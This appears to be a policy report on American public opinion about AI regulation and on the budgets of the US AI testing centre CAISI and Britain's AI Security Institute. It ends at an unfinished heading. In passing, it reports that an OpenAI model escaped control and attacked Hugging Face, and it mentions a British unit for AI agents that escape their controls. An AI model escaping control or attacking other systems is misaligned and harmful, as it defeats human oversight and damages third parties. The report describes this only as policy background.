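People who think badly of AI are much more likely to want stricter rules. In the spring edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI was 43% among those who expected a very positive effect on the country. It rose with each step towards pessimism and reached 83% among those who expected a very negative one. (Only 84 people were in the most positive group, so its figure is rough.)

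That link is with feelings about AI, not about the companies. The work of Aghion and colleagues suggests there should also be a link with feelings about the companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites similar findings about particular industries. For instance, people who trusted industry less supported rules on fossil fuels more, and people who distrusted businesses were more supportive of punitive environmental policies.

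In the largest test on AI, trust in technology firms did not significantly predict support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and Britain, in December 2025, and asked how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. People who saw AI as a risk agreed more strongly, and so did people who knew more about it. Trust in government and political ideology made no significant difference either.

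This seriously weakens the idea that hostility to the companies drives demand for oversight, but doesn't rule it out. The analysis compares people who see the same amount of risk in AI. If a scandal makes someone distrust the companies, that distrust could make AI seem more dangerous and so lead the person to want regulation. An analysis that holds perceived risk fixed would not count this effect of distrust. The question was also about technology companies in general, and trust in Apple may have little to do with AI.

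If people want regulation mainly because they perceive danger, news that a company hid evidence of a dangerous model should raise demand for regulation, while news that it overcharged its customers might only make people dislike it.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied randomly in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They also preferred governments to firms, but only about a quarter as strongly, and for AI in the workplace they had no clear preference between the two. The purpose of the rules mattered far more than who wrote them. If people think about spending in the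 same way, an advocate for CAISI would do better to explain what its testers look for than to attack the companies.

### What people say about paying for research

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) has the closest evidence on funding. The University of Wisconsin-Madison survey, conducted online in October 2025, asked 2,519 American adults whether they supported research that involves AI, federal funding for it and industry funding for it.

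| | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research that involves AI** | 61.2% | 19.4% | 19.5% | 10.4% | 6.5% |
| **Federal funding for it** | 46.5% | 21.3% | 32.2% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| **Industry funding for it** | 52.1% | 23.7% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 7.9% |

("Agree" and "disagree" include people who felt strongly or only somewhat.)

At least one American in seven backed the research but not federal money for it. Federal funding still had more supporters than opponents, but its strong opponents outnumbered its strong supporters. That could matter to a member of Congress, because people with strong views are the most likely to complain. Industry funding led federal funding by 5.6 points, as we would expect if people think the companies should pay, but that lead is small for such an unpopular industry.

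Eom and colleagues found that 62% of people with high confidence in science as an institution supported federal funding, compared with 32% of those with low confidence. The survey report mislabels some of its breakdowns by group, but this one matches the overall total. The gap fits Hetherington's argument that people who distrust an institution won't pay for work whose results they can't see.

The big weakness of these figures is that "research that involves AI" covers almost anything. One person may have thought of cancer scans and another of better chatbots. Research on keeping AI safe might be more popular because it addresses a worry most people have, or less popular because fewer people can picture it.

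An older survey suggests that the word "safety" increases support. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*, asked Americans which policies should happen immediately and which were bad ideas. More government funding of AI research was one of only three proposals with more opponents than immediate supporters (34% to 22%). But 59% wanted an international body to be set up immediately to monitor AI safety. That body would presumably cost money too, though the cost wasn't part of the question.

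The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation and uses opt-in panels, has come closest to asking about an evaluator's budget. In January 2025 it told 1,228 people that one evaluator, NIST, was "strapped for federal funding". It then asked about an independent foundation that could collect private and charitable money to support the agency's work. According to *AIPI Toplines* (2025), 43% were in favour, 18% were against and 39% weren't sure. Because the question proposed private money, it didn't measure support for public spending.

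In the same poll, 56% supported making CAISI permanent in law and 12% opposed it. Fewer people, 47%, supported a bill that would also set up testing facilities at government laboratories, hold prize competitions and provide data for research. The question included no cost, but some people may have guessed that these additions would cost money.

By June 2026, 64% of people supported making CAISI permanent and 17% opposed it, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The question's wording had changed, so the rise is only approximate. The institute gave people one argument for CAISI, that it would help American leadership, and one against, that it could add bureaucracy, but neither was about money. The poll is therefore good evidence that voters want CAISI to exist, but it doesn't measure how many would pay for it.

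### Taxing the companies

Pollsters have asked much more often about taking money from AI companies. Verasight asked about forcing AI companies to hand half of their stock to a public fund. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) reports that 69% were in favour. Support was still 64% when people heard that Senator Sanders backed the idea, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026). A levy of 0.1% of revenue would take far less from the companies.

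But people mostly want the money to go to themselves or to workers. JUST Capital found that 65% thought everyone should get a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies create, and the most popular way to do this was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) let people choose several ideas for dealing with AI, and the most popular was a tax that would pay for a dividend, chosen by 39.9%.

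A tax's popularity depends on how the money would be spent. In July 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked voters about taxing AI companies to fund four programmes, none of which was safety research. Support was 74% for job training, 74% for job creation, 70% for unemployment insurance and 59% for a universal basic income. The companies would pay in every case, so the 15-point range comes from what voters thought of the programmes.

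These results also show that distrust of government doesn't stop people from wanting public spending on AI's effects. Fortune (2026) reports that 80% of people in a poll by the Milken Institute and Harris wanted the government to start preparing programmes to help workers through the transition. According to Gizmodo, nearly 60% of people in another poll preferred federal help for workers who lose their jobs over incentives for technology companies. The wording was loaded, since it described the incentives as letting companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Still, voters seem quite willing to spend public money on AI when they think they might receive some of it. This agrees with the 2025 message test, in which messages about jobs moved people more than messages about extinction did.

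A safety levy needn't compete with a dividend, because it would be so small. $100 million paid out in cash would come to about 29 cents per American. The harder problem is that politicians who want to tax AI companies can choose to spend the money on something voters already like.

### How far the alternatives change the answer

Poll answers can depend heavily on the choices offered. The AI Policy Institute first asked people to choose between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with no special rules for AI, and 57% chose the ban while 21% chose to allow them. It then offered the same ban against allowing data centres whose AI systems would be subject to guardrails. Support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the guardrails.

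The institute concludes that voters' opposition is mainly to data centres without rules. This conclusion suits the institute, which campaigns for rules, and its test had flaws. The guardrails included job protections such as retraining, so some people may have changed their answers because of jobs. The institute also seems to have asked everyone both questions in the same order. A better test would have put each question to a separate, randomly chosen group.

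Still, opponents of data centres are either a minority or a large majority, depending on the question. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) offered 2,202 registered voters three choices in July. 29% said communities should limit the construction of data centres, 42% preferred stronger rules to protect residents, and 14% simply supported construction. ARI also lobbies for AI rules. When Annenberg and Fox News asked whether people supported or opposed data centres in their area, 61% and 67% respectively were opposed.

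The same thing would probably happen with money for CAISI. Most people would choose a tax-funded evaluator over letting companies test their own models, but support could fall sharply if the alternative were an evaluator that the companies pay for. An advocate and an opponent could each run an honest poll and get the result they wanted.

Survey results also depend on whether people can say they don't know. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems and 11% opposed it, which leaves nobody undecided. Yet when the same people had the option to say they didn't know enough about the Anthropic dispute, more than half chose it. Many of the 89% may have had no opinion on independent review until Verasight asked.

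The University of Maryland deals with this by showing people arguments for and against a policy before asking whether they support it. In its survey, 74% favoured making companies tell the government, on request, how they had trained AI that makes decisions. A majority had found the argument against this convincing, so this support should survive an opposition campaign better than support from people who haven't heard the arguments. But most voters will never hear such a balanced debate about CAISI.

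### An experiment that would answer the question

A survey experiment could find out how people feel about paying for AI safety, and whether distrust of the companies changes it. Each person would see one version of a question such as this:

*Congress is considering spending $100 million a year on [recipient]. The money would come from [payer]. Do you support this, oppose it, or not know?*

The survey software would fill in each blank at random.

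| Recipient | Payer |
|---|---|
| AI research | General taxes |
| University scientists who study how to make AI reliably do what people intend | A compulsory charge on AI companies |
| A government office that tests AI models for dangerous abilities | |

That makes six versions. Each respondent sees one at random, so apart from sampling error, any difference in support comes from the wording. Comparing the "AI research" version with the university version would show whether people assume that vaguely described funding benefits the industry.

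To test the effect of distrust, researchers would have half of the respondents first read a short, true story about an AI company behaving dishonestly, for example by misleading its investors. The story shouldn't make AI look dangerous, because it would then raise fear as well as distrust, and the researchers couldn't tell which had changed people's minds. They would also want to ask how much each person already distrusted AI companies, ideally in an earlier survey so that the question didn't make people more suspicious. Annenberg could do this easily, because 93% of the people in its spring survey answered again in the summer.

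Most polls are too small for this. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who support the two versions. The 1.96 sets the chance of finding a difference when there is none at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. If 50% support one version and 55% the other, then

n = 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

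or about 1,600 people per group, to be safe. With three recipients, the experiment needs about 4,800 people. The same people can be divided again by payer and by whether they read the story, so those comparisons cost nothing extra. Even the largest survey in Roser's collection had only 3,488 people. A poll of 1,000 split into two groups could reliably detect only a difference of about 9 points.

Weighting increases the required sample size further. Pollsters count some people more than others so that the sample resembles the country, which makes the results less precise. Tech Oversight (2025) published a YouGov survey that includes the usual formula, in which the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. That survey's factor was about 1.46. Annenberg's factor of 1.67 would raise 1,560 people per group to about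 2,600. Researchers could leave out the weights, since random assignment makes the groups comparable anyway, but the result would then describe the sample better than it described the country.

It is even harder to find out whether distrust changes how much support depends on who pays. Suppose a charge on companies is 5 percentage points more popular than general taxes among people who trust AI companies, and 10 points more popular among those who don't. Detecting the 5-point difference between the groups would take a sample of about 12,500 people, even if the groups were the same size.

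Lundgren and Tallberg's method is cheaper because each person judges many proposals. Their 2,012 American respondents rated 18 each, or about 36,000 ratings in total, but ratings from the same person aren't independent, so they provide less information than ratings from 36,000 separate people. Also, anyone who sees taxes and company charges side by side will think hard about who pays, whereas a voter who reads a headline about CAISI might not. Separate groups are therefore better for measuring how people react to a policy on its own, while side-by-side comparisons are better for predicting what happens once an opponent says the companies should pay.

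If hostility to AI companies helps the case for public funding, the story about the dishonest company should raise support for a tax-funded testing office. If hostility hurts by making safety money look like a handout, the story should lower support for tax-funded "AI research", and lower it less for the university version. If people simply want the companies to pay, the charge should be more popular than general taxes whatever the money is for. A survey can't fully test the view that public feeling hardly matters, because that view is about Congress, but the researchers could ask people whether their representative's vote on the money would affect how they voted. If nearly everyone said no, the other answers would matter much less.

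## The budget of the US government's AI testing centre

Congress has given CAISI the same $10 million in every budget since its founding, so its funding has not grown as Americans have turned against AI.

But the requests, bills and speeches about that $10 million changed a good deal in 2026, and they give some idea of what influences the people who write budgets.

### The first three budgets

The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, without a law establishing it. The leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it voluntarily, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026 and the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

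Congress failed to agree on ordinary spending bills for fiscal 2025 and instead passed a full-year stopgap law that mostly carried old amounts forward, so it didn't really choose the middle one of those budgets.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute CAISI and told it to concentrate on national security and foreign AI. The new administration disliked talk of AI safety and might have closed the office, but it kept the budget and justified it differently.

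CAISI has also received money without a vote specifically on CAISI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reports that CAISI got a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. This brought CAISI's working budget for 2026 to about $15 million. The government arranged the loan before the centre took its current name.

### Fiscal 2026: at least $55 million for NIST, at most $10 million for CAISI

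The House passed the 2026 spending bill that covers NIST by 397 votes to 28 on 8 January 2026, and the Senate passed it by 82 to 15 a week later. The bill's explanatory statement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, requires NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and provides "up to" $10 million for CAISI. CAISI may therefore receive less than $10 million.

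Some trade sites have confused the two figures. Cummings (2026), in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, wrote that CAISI had just received "its largest funding allocation in history: $55 million", although its allocation hadn't changed.

Congress rejected the administration's proposal to cut NIST's research and standards work by $150 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*. NIST received $1.85 billion in total. But *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from the agency's own managers, shows that about $663 million of this was for projects that individual members of Congress had requested, mostly for their own states and districts. Funding for NIST's laboratory programmes, which include CAISI, fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

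Members of Congress allocated 66 times CAISI's budget to earmarks. Weingast's account of committees would predict this preference, because a university will thank the senator who got it a new laboratory, but no particular group will thank a senator for a better test of whether models help with bioweapons.

### The administration's request for 2027

The White House made the first serious attempt to enlarge CAISI. Its 2027 budget request, sent to Congress in April 2026, proposed raising CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million. The $11 million is slightly above the $10 million that Congress had allowed. The request also proposed cutting funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

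The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing in July, puts the new total at $27 million instead. The figures seem to differ because Gates and Szakal include an adjustment of about $0.9 million to the existing budget and the committee does not. The committee also says the request would pay for 34 new posts in AI work.

The administration said the money would speed up AI innovation, spread American AI abroad and promote "America’s technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". CAISI would lead American testing of commercial AI for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats, and would analyse advanced Chinese models. About $5 million would go to research and to publishing evaluations, with the aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

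These reasons don't include distrust of AI companies. Officials may have had it in mind, but they evidently thought arguments about dominance and security would appeal more to a Republican Congress.

The administration wanted to increase funding for NIST's AI work from $56 million to $73 million, while cutting $28 million from its work on quantum technology and $19 million from biotechnology. Given those cuts, the increase must reflect a specific decision to favour AI testing rather than a general rise in science funding. Rivalry with China could explain that decision at least as well as public worry about AI could.

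The same 2027 spending bills contain much more money for the rivalry with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls, which keep sensitive technology away from hostile countries. The House version would give it $450 million, $215 million more than in 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. The increase alone is more than 20 times CAISI's budget. Congress can evidently raise an obscure office's budget quickly when it believes the office is needed against China.

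### What the money would buy

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. With $26 million, it could run basic evaluations and draft basic standards, but could do little work with industry or other countries. The administration's request is close to the smaller figure.

IFP's costings also allow a rough conversion from dollars to people. It puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. It adds 10% for other overheads, and then 18% of the result for outside contracts and computing. The number of staff is therefore about

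staff = budget ÷ ($350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18) = budget ÷ $454,000

| Yearly budget | Where the figure comes from | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress, fiscal 2026 | 22 |
| $20 million | House committee bill, June 2026 | 44 |
| $28 million | Administration's request for 2027 | 62 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate of what CAISI needs | 185 |
| $100 million | Representative Obernolte's proposal | 220 |

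By this formula, an extra $16 million should pay for 35 people, close to the 34 in the administration's request. The $10 million row slightly understates how many staff CAISI could afford in 2026 because it leaves out the loan.

A staff of 22 can test a few models a year for a few dangers, but it can't test every release from five leading developers while also drafting standards and briefing other agencies. The choice between $10 million and $100 million therefore affects how much of this work CAISI can do, though both sums are tiny shares of the federal budget.

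### The June vote

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to make CAISI permanent in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million.

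His stated reason was that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, gave a more political reason. He also wanted a higher figure, but thought the committee should authorise CAISI "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". Babin evidently feared that $100 million would reduce support for the bill later, but he didn't say whose support. He may have been thinking of members who dislike any new spending, so his remark is only weak evidence that members now find it awkward to vote for AI funding in particular.

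The $20 million is double what Congress was providing but well below what the president had asked for two months earlier. The draft that Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan at the start of June authorised $100 million. In April, Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026) had proposed just $10 million for 2027. These sums don't track public opinion, which didn't change tenfold between April and June. They look more like guesses about how much a particular bill could include and still pass. Even with $100 million authorised, CAISI would have had to fight for the money every year.

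The members also made little use of public anger. In the *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin supported more money for CAISI and spoke of American leadership and the Chinese Communist Party's heavy investment in AI.

The most heated exchange of the day was about data centres. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had planned an amendment to help NIST study how data centres' use of energy and water affects nearby communities. She said the Republican majority threatened to withdraw the bill if she offered it. The bill, which was about measuring that energy and water use more accurately, passed with one Republican opposed. Members quarrelled over the subject that angered voters most but settled CAISI's future quietly and without opposition, much as Culpepper's theory would suggest.

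The committee's unanimous vote also counts against the view that hostility to AI companies hurts public funding. OpenAI had publicly asked Congress to spend more on CAISI three weeks earlier, so members could have denounced the bill as a gift to OpenAI, but none voted against it. Still, few voters follow committee votes, and a vote of the whole House would be a harder test.

Four weeks later, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. At a hearing the next day, Obernolte said the incident "just underscores the urgency of CAISI’s mission" and again put its needs at close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", because testing experts can earn far more in private companies. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's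 senior Democrat, had already said she would have supported the $100 million amendment.

This is the clearest case of a news event strengthening a demand for CAISI funding. But Obernolte was talking about a dangerous model rather than a greedy company, which fits Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that perceived risk matters more than distrust of technology firms.

### The unfinished budget for 2027

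Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, and Congress still hasn't settled CAISI's budget for the year. The House bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than even the administration wanted. The House Democrats' summary criticises the cuts to science but doesn't mention CAISI. If the final law used the House total and also gave CAISI its $28 million, the other laboratory programmes would have to shrink by about 16%. CAISI's growth would in effect be funded from the budgets of NIST's other scientists, who also have supporters in Congress.

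The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bills on 12 November. The bill that covers NIST, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a draft for the committee to amend. It totals $81.1 billion, about $1 billion more than the House version. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists exports, fighting crime and American dominance in science and space as its main points. At its present $10 million, CAISI would account for about one part in 8,000 of the total, and few senators are likely to have a strong view on it.

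In November CAISI's allocation was still $10 million a year. The present Congress could agree on a final spending bill before its term ends, or extend last year's levels into 2027 and let the next Congress decide. Either way, the bills to make CAISI permanent, including Obernolte's bill and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

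Democrats will then control both chambers. Lofgren would normally be in line to chair the Science Committee, so the $100 million authorisation has a better chance there than it had in June. Some of the industry wants action too. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). President Trump would have little reason to veto the $28 million for CAISI, which he requested himself, but he might well object to a much larger sum that came with rules for the companies.

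The administration could also give CAISI more money without Congress. IFP points out that NIST's managers can move money between laboratories, and that the Commerce Department has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Voters would have almost no influence over either. A third option, which would require a law, is a foundation through which companies and charities could support CAISI's work. This would spare taxpayers the expense, but an evaluator that relied on gifts from AI companies would be at obvious risk of capture by those companies.

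### Fewer published results for the same money

CAISI's budget stayed flat in 2026, but the public got less for it. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that a new director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director, and the office has stopped publishing its research. By the time of the report, the office had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

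Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISI, so the details are uncertain. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because an office that serves the president's purposes may find it easier to get funding from the president's party but harder to tell the public something the president doesn't want to hear.

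CAISI has little protection against this. It is part of the Commerce Department, and no law defines its duties or who may see its results, so the commerce secretary was able to change its name and mandate in 2025 without asking Congress. Lieu's bill would establish CAISI in law and give staff a confidential way to report breaches of scientific integrity. But it would also bar agencies from using information a company shares with CAISI to regulate that company, and it would give CAISI no power to demand information. These limits might encourage companies to cooperate, but they would also prevent CAISI from becoming the check that people who distrust the companies say they want.

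The end of publication is a serious loss, whatever caused it. The 2027 request included money for publishing evaluations, but by 30 June a Republican senator had written a letter asking for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If voters support a government evaluator because they don't believe what companies say about their own models, secret results are of little use to them, and a bigger budget alone wouldn't fix this.

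The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, may also test AI. In June the White House gave it the job of evaluating the risks of advanced AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Most of the NSA's budget is secret, so the government may be spending more than CAISI's $10 million on testing AI without voters being able to tell.

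### Why OpenAI wants CAISI to have more money

OpenAI would prefer CAISI, rather than the NSA, to do the testing. In a policy paper published on 2 June, OpenAI asked Congress to make CAISI permanent and give it "sufficient funding", freer hiring rules and access to classified computers. The paper didn't name a sum. Sam Altman took the same request to Washington that week and argued against requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model, as Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reports.

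There are legitimate reasons for a company to want more funding for the centre that tests its models. The government has classified knowledge about biological and nuclear weapons that a company can't buy. Without it, OpenAI may be unable to tell whether an answer from its model would help someone build such a weapon. A clean result from a government laboratory is also more believable than one from the company itself. And if every leading developer has to take the same test, a careful company is less likely to lose business to a rival that skips testing.

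Delay is another reason, since a company that expects the government to test its models anyway will prefer a tester with enough staff to finish on time. On 25 June, the day of the committee vote, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the American government had made such a request before a launch, and the system for testing new models was still unfinished. Three weeks later, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the labs had learned they needed "a consistent and repeatable approach".

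A suspicious interpretation is that OpenAI is offering to support CAISI's budget as a substitute for regulatory power. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, OpenAI wants the government to have "capacity to evaluate models rather than authority to block them". Under OpenAI's plan, the most advanced models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation, but CAISI could only recommend changes. Congress would also override state laws on the same dangers.

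The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the order of these steps matters a great deal. California's law on advanced AI is already in force, with penalties, but nobody has yet worked out how to measure some of the dangers CAISI would test for. If Congress cancelled the state laws first, companies could face years with neither state rules nor federal tests for those dangers. The institute also worries about who would design the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop some of its methods together with the developers, and a body that keeps revising its own standards is open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology. A shortage of independent experts could therefore lead to capture even without bribes or threats. More money for CAISI would help, because it could hire its own experts.

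Eight days after OpenAI's paper, Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. A developer can therefore ask for a strong evaluator and also let it block releases, so OpenAI's refusal to do so supports the suspicious reading. But OpenAI's plan would let developers go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline, so a company that only wanted to escape scrutiny would want CAISI underfunded. OpenAI asked for CAISI to be well funded, and its plan would also require developers to publish what CAISI found.

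OpenAI probably wants competent testing, as long as the final decision stays with the company. Congress could accept OpenAI's support for the budget and still reject the conditions. The extra testers would be just as good at finding dangerous abilities whatever OpenAI's motives were. But OpenAI's support can't show that CAISI would be a strict examiner, and a politician who campaigns against AI companies might reasonably ask what OpenAI expects in return.

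### Budget dates beside public concern and incidents

| Date | CAISI's money | Public concern | AI events |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | New name and mandate, same budget | About half of each party more concerned than excited (Pew) | |
| January 2026 | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | | |
| April 2026 | Administration asks for $28 million | | Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released after officials had prepared the request, show a jump in hacking ability |
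| June 2026 | House committee backs authorising $20 million | 52% more concerned than excited (Pew) | White House asks OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 |
| July 2026 | Kratsios and Obernolte call for more | 61% oppose a local data centre, up from 49% about four months earlier (Annenberg) | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face |
| September–October 2026 | Fiscal 2027 begins without a final budget | 35% name AI among their most important issues (AP-NORC) | Companies' leaders give grim warnings; Trump announces a voluntary safety pact |
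| November 2026 | Still $10 million; Senate committee releases its draft | Democrats win the midterms | |

Public worry about AI grew for three years without any increase in CAISI's regular funding, which rules out a simple version of the claim that hostility to AI companies raises funding. There is just as little support for the claim that hostility reduces it, since nobody in Congress tried to cut CAISI's funding either.

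Beyond that, there are too few budgets to learn much from. Suppose someone tried to explain CAISI's money with an equation such as

budget = a + b × hostility + c × AI incidents + d × rivalry with China

where a, b, c and d are numbers to be estimated. There are four figures to work with: $10 million three times, and one request for $28 million that Congress hasn't granted. An equation with four unknown numbers will fit four figures perfectly in almost every case. It would fit just as well if the price of Nvidia's shares took the place of hostility.

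More years of data would help, but the causes would still be hard to separate because they tend to change at the same time. The attack on Hugging Face made AI look more dangerous, gave officials a security argument and probably made some people angrier at OpenAI. If CAISI gets more money in 2027, any of these could plausibly explain the increase.

In June 2026 NIST was already working on its request for fiscal 2028, more than 15 months before that year begins. If it kept to the same timetable for 2027, officials started planning CAISI's increase around the middle of 2025, so they can't have been responding to the data-centre disputes or the warnings of 2026. The administration's request for 2028, due in early 2027, will be the first that officials could have written with that public anger in mind.

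## Safety institutes and alignment grants in Britain and elsewhere

Britain's AISI has had far more money than CAISI from the start. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government promised an initial £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which became AISI that November, when Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. AISI has since said its funding is about £66 million a year, which is eight or nine times CAISI's $10 million, depending on the exchange rate. If CAISI's temporary loan is included, AISI's funding is about six times as large.

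The funding gap between AISI and CAISI is about to grow. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promised AISI an additional £120 million in the October Budget but did not specify how many years the money would cover. If AISI keeps its £66 million a year and spreads the new money over three years, it will have £106 million a year, about 14 times what CAISI gets.

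### What ministers said the money was for

In 2023 the case for AISI was mostly about British leadership, and partly about distrust of the companies' own tests. In April the government promised the first £100 million for a taskforce that it said would help Britain build and adopt safe AI, and compared it to the taskforce that had bought Covid-19 vaccines. Sunak, who wanted Britain to lead the world on AI safety, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street, and the three companies promised early access to their models. When he announced the institute in October, he argued that only the organisations building AI were testing it for safety, that they had incentives to compete, and that the country shouldn't rely on them "marking their own homework".

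Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election and justified it mainly by security and growth. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name reflected its work on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), described the government's plans for growth through AI and then said that "none of that is possible unless we can mitigate the risks". In a Lords debate in June 2026, a minister defended the institute on grounds of sovereignty and security, and pointed out that it was one of a handful of organisations to get Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

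In January 2026 the prime minister and the technology secretary condemned Elon Musk's companies X and xAI over sexualised images made by their chatbot, Grok. By October ministers were criticising the whole industry. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, compared the present to the 1830s in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but the state couldn't enforce them. It then created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that when technology shifts the balance of power, "the government has to protect those who bear the costs", and that this takes expert institutions as well as laws. He also boasted of standing up to "the richest man in the world", meaning Musk. Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warns tech giants cannot be trusted to police themselves*, reported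 the government's warning that Britain could not rely on the companies to police their own systems.

The £120 million came 12 days after the speech. On the day of the announcement, *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* (Hughes and Lloyd, 2026) reported a senior minister's warning about "tech barons". In the Budget speech itself, the chancellor, John Healey, said that "nowhere is the necessary role for the state clearer than in AI" (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026).

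This is the best example so far of an evaluator getting a large increase while politicians attack AI companies, but the companies' unpopularity may not be the only reason for it. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the money to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. The same Budget included £40 million for a unit to detect and respond to AI agents that escape their controls, which looks like a response to a danger rather than to unpopular companies. The Treasury justified AISI's £120 million by saying that Britain should stay "at the forefront" of understanding AI and help develop technical standards. It didn't criticise the companies, and it called a large gift from two of them a "vote of confidence" in Britain.

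Hostility to AI companies may have helped AISI get its latest increase, but it can't explain why AISI was already so much better funded than CAISI. The funding gap began in 2023, when the prime minister didn't want to rely on the companies' own tests but was still courting the companies.

### A prime minister's project

The British system of government explains part of the gap. Sunak didn't need a legislative committee to approve £100 million, whereas Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment for CAISI in committee. A British prime minister with a majority can usually get funding for a small institute that interests them.

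A prime minister can also reorganise AISI at short notice. In July 2026, Andy Burnham's new government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI had been part of, and moved AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, said that such changes take 12 months and that "12 months is an eternity in AI". He asked the government to make sure that AISI didn't lose momentum.

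AISI seems to have benefited from the move, at least financially. It is now closer to the prime minister, and its funding increase came within four months. CAISI has reportedly moved closer to the White House too, but it stopped publishing its research. AISI has no law of its own to protect it from the same treatment. It has kept its money and independence mainly because three prime ministers in a row have wanted it to.

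### The Alignment Project

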